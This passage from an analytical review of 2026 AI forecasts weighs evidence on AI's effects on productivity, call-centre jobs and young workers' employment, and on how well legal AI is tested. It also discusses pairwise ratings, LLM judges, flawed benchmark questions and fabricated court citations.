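At the time of the forecast, the evidence that AI made programmers more productive was less solid than Landay suggested. The trials by Cui and colleagues had found large gains, but the experienced developers in METR's study had been slower with AI. METR now thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, partly because of what participants told it. The developers' reluctance to work without AI also suggests this, although people can also be reluctant to give up a tool that only makes work more pleasant.

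Writing code accounts for only 25% to 35% of the work of software development, according to Dubach (2026). The rest includes planning, testing and review. By the formula above, doubling the speed of coding would raise total productivity by 14% to 21%, and even instant coding would raise it by only 33% to 54%. AI agents can exceed these limits if they also take over testing and review, but then somebody has to decide how far to trust an AI that checks another AI's code.

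In McKinsey's survey, software engineering ranked only in the middle of the functions where companies reported that AI had cut costs. It ranked higher for revenue gains, third after marketing and sales, and product development.

Part of the benefit may show up in other budgets. Almost a third of the respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one piece of software because it could build its own with AI coding agents. A firm that does this may spend more on engineering but less overall. The saving is easy to overstate, though, because the firm has to maintain the software itself.

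The exception for programming therefore looks right in direction by late 2026, though nobody has a reliable estimate of its size.

### Call centres

The strongest evidence of higher productivity in call centres is older. Brynjolfsson and two co-authors studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. Answering customers was most of the agents' job, so a gain on that task would shrink less across the whole job than in the office example.

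McKinsey's respondents put service operations, which include customer support, near the top of the list for cost reductions. TP, a large operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The chief executive of TaskUs, another operator, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. Such promises to investors are weaker evidence than results.

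If AI is replacing call-centre staff, the number of jobs should be falling. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that worldwide employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the steepest fall was in the most recent quarter.

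A slow economy could also have caused this, so Revelio Labs compared call centres with other office work in the same middle-income countries. Employment in the two had grown together before ChatGPT came out. Since then, it has stalled or fallen in call centres but kept growing in other office work. That makes a general slump an unlikely cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in customer service, such as better self-service websites.

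Most people who leave don't move up. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs go into technical support, customer success (helping clients get value from a product), software or data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

The US has seen a similar decline. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, reports that the official count of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in its April issue. Between 30% and 45% of contact-centre workers leave each year, so employers can shrink their workforce considerably by not replacing everyone who leaves, but they still have to hire hundreds of thousands of people.

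Other reports seem to contradict this. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, May 2026) described overseas call-centre employment as "still skyrocketing". *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding. The industry's association says contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers that year.

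Both can be true, because the Philippine total includes back-office and IT work as well as call centres. The country can also gain jobs while the world loses them if companies move calls there from richer countries. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in high-income countries, which would fit such a move. Its data may also miss some call-centre workers, because it relies heavily on online professional profiles, which not all of them have.

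Employment is an indirect measure of productivity. If AI lets each agent handle 14% more calls and the number of calls stays the same, a centre needs about 12% fewer agents. But if support becomes cheap enough that companies offer more of it, the number of agents can stay the same or even rise. So AI may have helped call centres in the Philippines even though employment grew there, and the worldwide fall of 5.3% doesn't measure how much it has helped. The fall, the earlier study and the reported savings together make Landay's exception for call centres fairly convincing, but the cuts so far are much smaller than the 25% to 50% that TaskUs's chief executive had in mind.

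## Monthly measurement of AI's effect on jobs

Brynjolfsson expected better data to settle disputes like those over call centres and productivity. He told Lynch that in 2026 arguments about AI's economic impact would "finally give way to careful measurement". He forecast dashboards that would work like real-time national accounts, showing for each task and occupation where AI was raising productivity, displacing workers or creating new roles. He expected the debate to move from whether AI matters to how quickly its effects were spreading and who was being left behind.

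### The AI Economic Indicators

Six months later, on June 10, Brynjolfsson's own lab launched a free website of this kind. As the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced, the AI Economic Indicators have three parts:

- The Canaries Dashboard follows employment by occupation and age every month, using ADP's payroll records. Its name refers to the canaries that miners once took underground to warn them of gas.
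- The Transformation Tracker, called the Takeoff Tracker at launch, checks 12 national statistics for signs that AI is transforming the US economy.
- The Adoption Monitor collects surveys of how many people and firms use AI, including the survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues.

ADP runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million US workers, about one in six. The dashboard uses a much smaller sample. It started with 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022, according to the lab's first research note, *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The lab measures changes from that month because OpenAI released ChatGPT then.

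The sample is "balanced", meaning it includes only firms with records for the whole five-year period. Otherwise, a hospital chain that switched its payroll to ADP would look like a sudden boom in nursing jobs. But the rule also excludes every firm that opened or closed in that time. If banks hire fewer analysts and new start-ups hire them instead, the dashboard shows only the loss at the banks. The lab acknowledges that its sample represents neither the US labour market nor ADP's own clients.

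### How the Canaries study works

The dashboard grew out of a study that first appeared in August 2025. In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, proceeded as follows:

1. They took monthly payroll records from January 2021 to June 2026 for a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month.
2. They gave each worker an occupation code based on the job title. About 30% of the titles were missing, so where possible they used the same worker's code from another month.
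3. They gave each occupation an AI exposure score and sorted the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.
4. They divided the workers into six age groups, the youngest aged 22 to 25, and compared how employment in each had changed since November 2022.

The exposure scores come from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, who broke each occupation down into tasks. For the version used here, GPT-4 judged whether an LLM could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task counts fully if the LLM could do this by itself, half if it would need extra software, and otherwise not at all. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four of which counted fully and four half, would score 0.6.

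These scores estimate what AI could do, regardless of how much people use it, so a bookkeeper at a firm that bans chatbots has the same score as one who uses them all day.

### The 19% gap

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

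Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also did not find widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The 19% gap combines an 11% fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations with growth in their employment in other occupations, so it isn't the share who lost their jobs. Exposed employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had less exposed ones. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47, a total of 98. The kinds of jobs young people held had therefore changed much more than the number of jobs. Still, a 2% fall in total employment is a poor result when employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%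 for those aged 35 to 40.

Dividing one group by the other also makes a shift between them look larger. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 workers, and 100 young people who would once have found exposed jobs take less exposed ones instead. The ratio is then 900/1,100, or 0.82, which is a gap of 18%, even though just as many young people are working as before. Some may be in worse jobs, which matters but is a different problem from unemployment.

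The study's headline measure has also changed, so the new figure isn't directly comparable with the old ones. Earlier versions gave 13% and then 16%, from regressions that adjusted for whatever was happening at each firm. The new measure is a simple ratio, and on it the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the ratio because it requires no modelling choices, and they report that the firm-level regressions were sensitive to how they processed the data. However, the ratio doesn't remove any other influences on employment.

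### Did AI cause it?

In a note released with the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers called the results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

Their best evidence that AI is the cause comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people bring to Claude, and separates automation, where the user hands over the task, from collaborative use, where the user and AI work together. Young workers' employment fell in occupations with a lot of automation, by about 10% for each standard deviation of automation, but it didn't fall with collaborative use. The link with automation weakened steadily with age, and among workers over 40, collaborative use went with slightly faster job growth. Rising interest rates probably wouldn't produce that pattern, but it isn't proof, because the tasks people hand over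 to Claude may also be the easiest to outsource.

Some of the obvious alternative explanations fit the evidence poorly. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and some economists blamed higher rates for the weak hiring. However, jobs sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the estimate almost unchanged, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The gap also remained when the researchers excluded technology firms or computer occupations.

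Education is a much more serious problem. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves this fall to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of roughly 19 points to a rise of 3, which includes zero.

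AI may be particularly good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Or something else may have hurt young graduates, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic. The payroll data can't easily separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI.

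The timing suggests that AI caused at most part of the gap. Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, but by November 2022 they were back to about their earlier position relative to other jobs, so the end of that boom doesn't fully explain the later fall. But the lab's *Canaries Dashboard* page notes that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier ones. The 19% figure includes all changes since 2022. AI models could do very little then, as *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), points out.

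The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in ADP's data but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with an interval that included zero. The gaps in professional, information and financial services are similar in the two sources, at 23 and 21 points. They differ sharply in education, health care and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau revised its population estimates. So the decline in office work is probably real, but the 19% can't safely be applied to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

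ADP's payroll records are confidential, so other researchers cannot easily check the results, although anyone can download the totals by occupation. ADP also supports the lab financially. It had the right to review the paper, but only to prevent the release of confidential information.

### Why other studies give different answers

Five other studies are especially useful for comparison. Yale University's Budget Lab and *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) both use the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studies remote work alongside AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of chatbot use to official records in Denmark. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 1.25 billion job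 advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries.

| Research | Who is covered | Outcome | Measure of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22–25 at ADP client firms | Number employed | Exposure of the occupation | 19% gap |
| Yale's Budget Lab | All US workers | Employment | Exposure of the occupation | Little relationship |
| Fairlie and Wu | US graduates aged 22–25 | Unemployment | Mainly the date: summer 2026 against earlier summers | No significant rise |
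| Lambert and Schindler | People with online career profiles | Junior share of new hires | Exposure, alongside remote work | Falls, but remote work explains it |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces | Earnings and hours | Actual use of chatbots | No effect larger than 2% |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Foreign branches of companies that adopt AI | Junior share of staff | Adoption, judged from job advertisements | Falls, mainly because senior jobs grow |

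Some of these results are compatible. Yale's finding concerns the whole workforce, and workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample. If 57% of them had exposed jobs, those in exposed jobs were about 4% of all workers, and an 11% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by less than half a percent. A household survey of the whole workforce would be very unlikely to detect that.

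Fairlie and Wu studied people who had left college with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. They focused on June to August because these graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher then than in the rest of the year. The rate did not rise unusually in summer 2026, compared with either earlier summers or the rates for older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added almost two points to the rate, but this broader measure didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

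This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the job market for graduates. It is weaker evidence about the Canaries study's finding, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works as a home health aide adds to the 19% gap but not to Fairlie and Wu's unemployment rate. Their study also has a weaker link to AI, since the timing of a change alone can't show what caused it. When they looked at occupations, they found some connection between unemployment in 2026 and the availability of remote work.

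Chandar, who also worked on the Canaries study, and Klein Teeselink show why a falling share of junior staff can mislead. Suppose an office has 40 junior and 60 senior employees and hires 20 more seniors. The junior share falls from 40% to 33%, but nobody has lost a job and the office has not cut its junior hiring. Something like this seems to have happened at the foreign branches of companies that adopted AI, where total employment may even have grown slightly. Foreign branches are useful to study, since they probably adopt AI because the parent company does and not because of the local job market.

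Lambert and Schindler's result is harder to reconcile with the Canaries study. They argue that firms became less keen on inexperienced staff after the shift to remote work, plausibly because new employees learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. Remote jobs also tend to have high AI exposure. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied the method as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler define "junior" by role and Brynjolfsson's team by age, or because the online profiles Lambert and Schindler used may be out of date.

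Remote work also can't explain why young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed jobs that are difficult to do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and office clerk. So remote work may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The Danish study is the strongest challenge to an AI explanation, because it measures whether people and firms use AI. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers reported benefits. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2%. An earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported that this also held for early-career jobs. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, employment among young Danes in exposed occupations followed much the same pattern as in the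 US, but did not differ between firms that encouraged their staff to use AI and firms that didn't. If AI were causing the decline, it would probably be worse at the firms that use AI most.

One possible reply is that the two years ended in late 2024, before most of the improvement in AI agents. Another is that employees often use chatbots whether or not their employer encourages it, so encouragement may be a poor measure of use. Firms may also cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) follows both exposure and adoption because a study of adoption alone would miss firms that acted in advance. There is also contrary evidence from the US, where Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't.

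AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people for some kinds of office work since about 2024, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. The automation pattern and the still-widening gap are difficult to explain without AI. But the results for education and for Danish firms make it hard to believe that AI explains the full 19%.

### The Transformation Tracker

The lab uses "transformation" to mean explosive growth, in which machines replace human labour so thoroughly that building more machines is enough to keep the economy growing. The idea of looking for early signs comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who concluded in 2021 that such growth was not near.

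On July 1, six of the tracker's 12 indicators were in the "neutral" category, four in "mild evidence" and two in "strong evidence". In May, the counts were seven, three and two. *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the tracker's page, says there is "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

The lab grades each indicator by fitting a statistical model to the indicator's history up to 2019 and simulating how it might have moved afterwards by chance. A current value above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one above 80% as mild. By chance alone, about two or three of the 12 indicators should reach at least "mild". Six did, but some of the indicators overlap, so these are not six independent signs.

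The two "strong" results are also less impressive than they sound. The share of national income that goes to the owners of capital and the share of business assets made up of software and research were both rising long before ChatGPT. The lab compares them with their 2010 levels instead of extending the earlier trend, so a rise that merely continues can count as strong evidence. It chose this method because a trend that persists may itself be a sign of transformation. But growth in output and in productivity, which are more direct measures, showed no break from the past.

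### Trackers built elsewhere

California introduced its own monthly tracker two weeks after Stanford did. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) built the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* with the state's employment department, using unemployment insurance claims. Up to May 2026, they found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI. But claims had increased among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries.

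In the September update, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4.4% when the researchers scored occupations by what AI could do, and by 9.1% when they scored them by how people had been observed using it. A tracker that publishes only one exposure score would not show this kind of uncertainty.

People normally qualify for unemployment benefits only after losing a job, so California's tracker, which relies on unemployment claims, misses graduates who were never hired. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that AI affects jobs mainly by reducing hiring, California's figures could stay steady while new workers struggled. The two trackers are useful together because California's would show a wave of layoffs across the state's firms and the other would show a slow fall in hiring.

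### Did measurement replace argument?

The dashboards Brynjolfsson forecast now exist, and the *Canaries Dashboard* has monthly updates. Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reported there that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with a decline. The lab last updated the dashboard on October 21.

This prediction came only partly true, because the indicators cover less than Brynjolfsson said they would. The payroll data shows workers' occupations but not their tasks, so information about tasks comes only from exposure scores and records of Claude's use. The indicators measure productivity for the whole country, not by occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say that the emergence of new kinds of work still needs to be tracked.

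As far as anyone can tell, the forecast that executives would check AI exposure every day did not come true. It was always unlikely, because the figures change only once a month and describe an occupation across thousands of firms, whereas a manager needs to know about one firm's staff. A retailer checks its sales every morning because it can change a price or reorder stock that afternoon, but it could do little that quickly about a 3% fall in the employment of young office workers nationwide.

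Policymakers showed more interest. California's employment department helped to create a tracker, and SIEPR wrote its brief for policymakers. Brynjolfsson forecast that policymakers would use the data to target training, safety nets and innovation policy. Helping to build a tracker is a step towards that, but there is no clear example of a government using the data this way, so this part of the forecast did not come true either.

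Measurement did not replace argument either. Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, who feared that 2026's graduates could face the highest unemployment in years, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Economists have better data than they did a year ago, which is real progress, but they still disagree about whether AI has affected young workers at all, a question Brynjolfsson had expected to be settled. When Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, asked about the decline in young people's jobs, even Brynjolfsson began his answer with "Whatever it is". In August, his lab said it aimed "not to declare the labor-market effects of AI settled" but to make them measurable, which is more modest than the forecast.

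Brynjolfsson controlled the part of his prediction that came true, so the trackers from California and Revelio Labs are better evidence that he saw a wider trend. But Yale's Budget Lab had already published an analysis of AI and the job market in October 2025, two months before he predicted such measurement.

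## Testing AI on legal and other professional work

Nyarko expected careful measurement to reach law firms and courts as well as economics. Nyarko told Lynch that firms and courts might stop asking whether AI can write and start asking how well it works, on what and at what risk. Tests designed for law would become a basic requirement. They would cover accuracy, sound citations, turnaround time and the risk of exposing privileged material, such as confidential messages between lawyers and clients. Nyarko also forecast that AI would move beyond first drafts to reasoning across many documents, for example to find court decisions that count against a client's argument.

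Legal and other professional work is difficult to mark because, unlike a multiple-choice test, it has no answer key. Two lawyers can write very different memos about the same dispute and both do a good job. Nyarko named two methods for marking such work, pairwise preference ranking and LLM-as-judge, and cited GDPval as a benchmark that uses them.

### Pairwise ranking

In pairwise ranking, a judge sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one. After many such comparisons, the organisers give each AI model a rating on a scale borrowed from chess. The ratings predict how often model A will beat model B:

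P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%.

The AI Index uses ratings from Arena, a website where the public votes on answers from two unnamed models. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best US model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. With a 39-point lead, the US model should win about 56% of comparisons between the two, or 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)).

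The AI Index also gives this lead as 2.7%, but the percentage means very little because only the difference between two ratings matters. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage to 1.6% without changing any of the predictions.

A rating also can't show whether either answer was good. If two models both invent a court case, the one that writes the more elegant brief still gains points. Companies can also influence the ratings. Singh and colleagues, whose 2025 analysis the AI Index cites, argued that Arena's rankings become less reliable if companies can test several versions of a model and swap them without a public record. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, the ratings have a typical error of 10 points, and the company publishes only the highest rating. That rating will be about 15 points too high on average, which is more than the 14-point gap between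 xAI and OpenAI in March.

### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used pairwise comparisons to test AI on professional work. They work at OpenAI, so this is a case of a company testing its own products alongside its competitors'. They built the benchmark in three steps:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within these they chose 44 occupations, including lawyers, that earn the most in total and consist mostly of computer work.
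2. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.
3. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's work with a professional's, without labels to show which was which.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own models did worse, which makes a bias towards OpenAI less likely. By the day HAI published the outlook, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 70.9%, a figure Arora (2025) examined in *GDPVAL*. In later updated results, the best model scored roughly 74%.

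The newest scores come from a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the order of these three could easily be due to chance. The leaderboard rates only models, so it doesn't show how the newest ones compare with professionals.

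Even a win against a professional is limited evidence that a model can do the job. The graders sometimes disagreed, and presentation influenced them. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work and layout carefully, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The comparisons were also not completely blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The tasks came with full instructions, whereas a lawyer often has to find out what the client needs, and the models did worse with less context. GDPval also excluded work that requires talking to people or using a firm's own software. With only five graded tasks per occupation, it provides very little evidence about law in particular.

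A win rate also leaves out the cost of the losses. Suppose a task takes a lawyer seven hours, and checking the AI's draft takes one. If the draft is usable with probability p, and the lawyer otherwise starts again, the expected time is

1 + 7 × (1 − p) hours

If every win or tie in GDPval meant a usable draft, a score of 47.6% would cut the time to 4.7 hours, and 70.9% would cut it to 3.0. If fewer than one in seven drafts were usable, using AI would take longer than working without it. But this calculation holds only if the lawyer spots every bad draft, and a single mistake that reaches a judge can do harm that far outweighs the hours saved.

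### Letting an LLM mark the work

Each GDPval comparison took an expert over an hour. To save time, testers can have an LLM judge the answers instead. They give it the task, the answer and usually a list of criteria written by experts, such as "the memo identifies the filing deadline". The LLM then checks the answer against each criterion or picks the better of two answers.

LLM judges tend to be biased toward longer answers, answers in a particular position (often the first), and text written by themselves or a similar model. Testers can reduce the position bias by running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. Using a panel of judges from different companies helps reduce the bias toward a model's own text, but not a bias toward long answers that all the judges share.

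The usual way to check an automated grader is to have people grade a sample of the same work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They still recommend human graders. Even 71% is a low standard if graders only have to pick the better of two answers, because two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

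Automated grading does better where there is a right answer. On a set of olympiad mathematics proofs, an automated grader's scores had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with experts' scores, according to Stanford HAI. A high correlation doesn't rule out systematic error, because a grader that gave every proof one point more than the experts did would still have a perfect correlation. The test's creators recommend human checks when the result matters, as it usually does with legal filings.

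### Legal benchmarks and their scores

The table shows four tests of legal or similar work. The first three sets of scores come from the AI Index and date from early 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the fourth in September.

| Benchmark | Who publishes it | What it tests | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Lawyers and computer scientists who contributed tasks | Six kinds of legal reasoning, such as applying a rule to facts | 87.4% |
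| CaseLaw v2 | Vals.ai, a company that tests AI | Questions about recent US and Canadian court decisions | 73.4% |
| CorpFin v2 | Vals.ai | Questions about credit agreements, some over 200 pages long | 68.3% |
| GDP.pdf | Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers | Professional questions that draw on 4,592 pages of documents | 33.2% |

The scores fall as the documents get longer, but part of the drop comes from the scoring method. GDP.pdf gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion. It has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or about 13 per task if there is one task for each document. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would score 92% if each criterion counted separately, but only about a third if answers had to meet all 13. The stricter rule is closer to what a client wants, since a contract review is poor if it misses the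 one important clause.

CaseLaw v2 is the most direct test of the multi-document reasoning Nyarko had in mind, because some of its questions require several cases. It uses decisions published after most of the models were trained, so those models can't simply remember them. The best model, GPT-5.1, answered about three quarters of the questions correctly. The older GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of several newer and generally stronger models. Models often relied on general knowledge instead of the documents provided, even when told not to. The ranking isn't very secure, because the official test set has only 104 questions, which gives a score of 73% a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

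The strictest rule on invented material comes from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. Its benchmark has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, three judges mark each piece of work against a list of criteria, and someone also checks it against the source documents. Work that contains a serious invention gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. Harvey has an interest in tests that suit its product, but it has handed the running of this one to another firm, and the rule makes high scores harder to get.

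None of these benchmarks measures how much time a lawyer saves. Nyarko wanted more attention to gains in real workflows, such as billing and document management, and scores on isolated questions don't measure those gains. The AI Index describes growing support for tests in which a person and an AI do a task together. Such tests would suit law well, because a lawyer has to take responsibility for the result anyway.

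### Can benchmarks be trusted?

Nyarko hoped that benchmarks would steer AI developers towards harder work. The main objection is that benchmarks are becoming less reliable, which is one of the AI Index's central findings. Models reach top scores on new tests within months, and some were trained on the questions. Developers also disclose less about how they run tests, and the Index's co-chairs write that independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report".

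The AI Index's figure for invalid benchmark questions is wrong, however. It says that up to 42% of the questions on widely used benchmarks are invalid, with the highest rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figure comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which used statistics to pick out the most suspicious questions and had experts inspect the top 50. On GSM8K, 21 of those 50 questions, or 42%, turned out to be invalid. That percentage measures how well the search worked, but the AI Index reported it as the benchmark's error rate. In the data the paper used, 88 of 997 GSM8K questions had been labelled invalid, or about 9%.

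Truong and colleagues' method uses a model of test-taking in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The model has the same form as the pairwise formula, with the question in place of the opponent. If that model is right, AI systems that do well overall should also do better on each question. A question that strong systems fail and weak ones pass is therefore suspect, and its answer key may be wrong. The method is less dependable when a benchmark tests several unrelated skills, since a system can be good at one and bad at another.

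Even a 9% error rate in a benchmark can matter a lot near the top of a ranking. Truong and colleagues cite a revision of GSM8K that moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. If the best models get almost everything right, most of their remaining "mistakes" may be on questions where the answer key is wrong.

Keeping questions secret stops developers from training on them, but also stops outsiders from finding the faulty ones. Harvey's tasks are private, whereas anyone, including the companies whose models will be tested, can download the 220 graded GDPval tasks. No solution is perfect, but an independent body could hold the questions and check them.

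Nyarko helped to propose something similar in July, in a paper with Neel Guha and others that examines who has the money, data and incentive to test legal AI. According to Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), the paper suggests that a public body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could do the testing, as NIST already does for facial recognition. If less money is available, it suggests that testers concentrate on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask an ordinary chatbot for advice. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the paper, said that "we know surprisingly little" about how well legal AI systems perform.

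The objection weakens the case for relying on any one score, but a flawed test of citations is still better than a salesperson's promise if the buyer knows about the flaws.

### Invented citations

LLMs can produce convincing references to court cases that never existed. The problem became famous in 2023, when a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about such material. It had 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By mid-November 2026 it had more than 2,000, Hicks (2026) reported in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. It grew by about 1,300 decisions in less than eleven months,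 roughly twice as many as in all of 2025.

These numbers do not show that AI tools became less accurate. More people used them, judges probably got better at noticing fake cases, and Charlotin may have added some older decisions late. Working out an error rate would also require knowing how many filings used AI without trouble.

Most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves, but large companies' lawyers make the same mistake. In August, lawyers defending the insurer State Farm admitted that AI had generated fake cases in their filings, according to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026). The opposing lawyers, who represented a homeowner, had found the fake cases.

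Citations to non-existent cases are also the easiest errors to catch. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* lists five kinds of citation error. A database lookup can show that a case doesn't exist, or that a reference leads to a different case from the one named. Someone has to read the decision to catch the other three, which are a wrong page number, an inaccurate quotation, and a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point. A benchmark that only checked whether cases exist would miss all three.

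### What courts and law firms did

Courts responded mainly with penalties. In March a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Opposing lawyers have also learned that they can claim payment for time spent exposing fake cases. An article on fake cases that ran in both Bloomberg Government and Stanford CIS described an Illinois law firm and one of its partners who had to pay $59,500 to the firm that caught them. If a lawyer saves $600 by skipping two hours of checks on a brief, an order of that size equals the savings from about 100 briefs.

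Penalties have not stopped fake citations. Pfefferkorn noted in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that they kept appearing despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Fake citations from people without lawyers are less surprising, because those people may never have heard of any of these.

Court rules on AI use vary by jurisdiction. Two Florida court circuits require people who represent themselves to disclose AI use and certify that they have checked their citations and facts, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation Requires Early In-House Scrutiny*. Illinois's Supreme Court allows AI as long as its use meets existing legal and ethical standards (News From The States' *AI-generated fake content mars legal cases, states want guardrails*). North Carolina's Supreme Court has adopted no rule and leaves the matter to local districts, according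 to Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*. These rules make people responsible for what they file, but they don't require an AI tool to pass any test.

Law firms bought AI anyway. In a Bloomberg Law survey from spring 2025, 51% of more than 750 respondents said their firms had bought or invested in generative AI tools, and another 21% said they planned to buy some within a year (cited in Route Fifty's (2026) version of the News From The States article). Hicks reports that 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that more than 60% of federal judges had tried AI at least once. These surveys show rapid adoption, but not whether anyone asked for test results first.

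### AI-written lawsuits in four state courts

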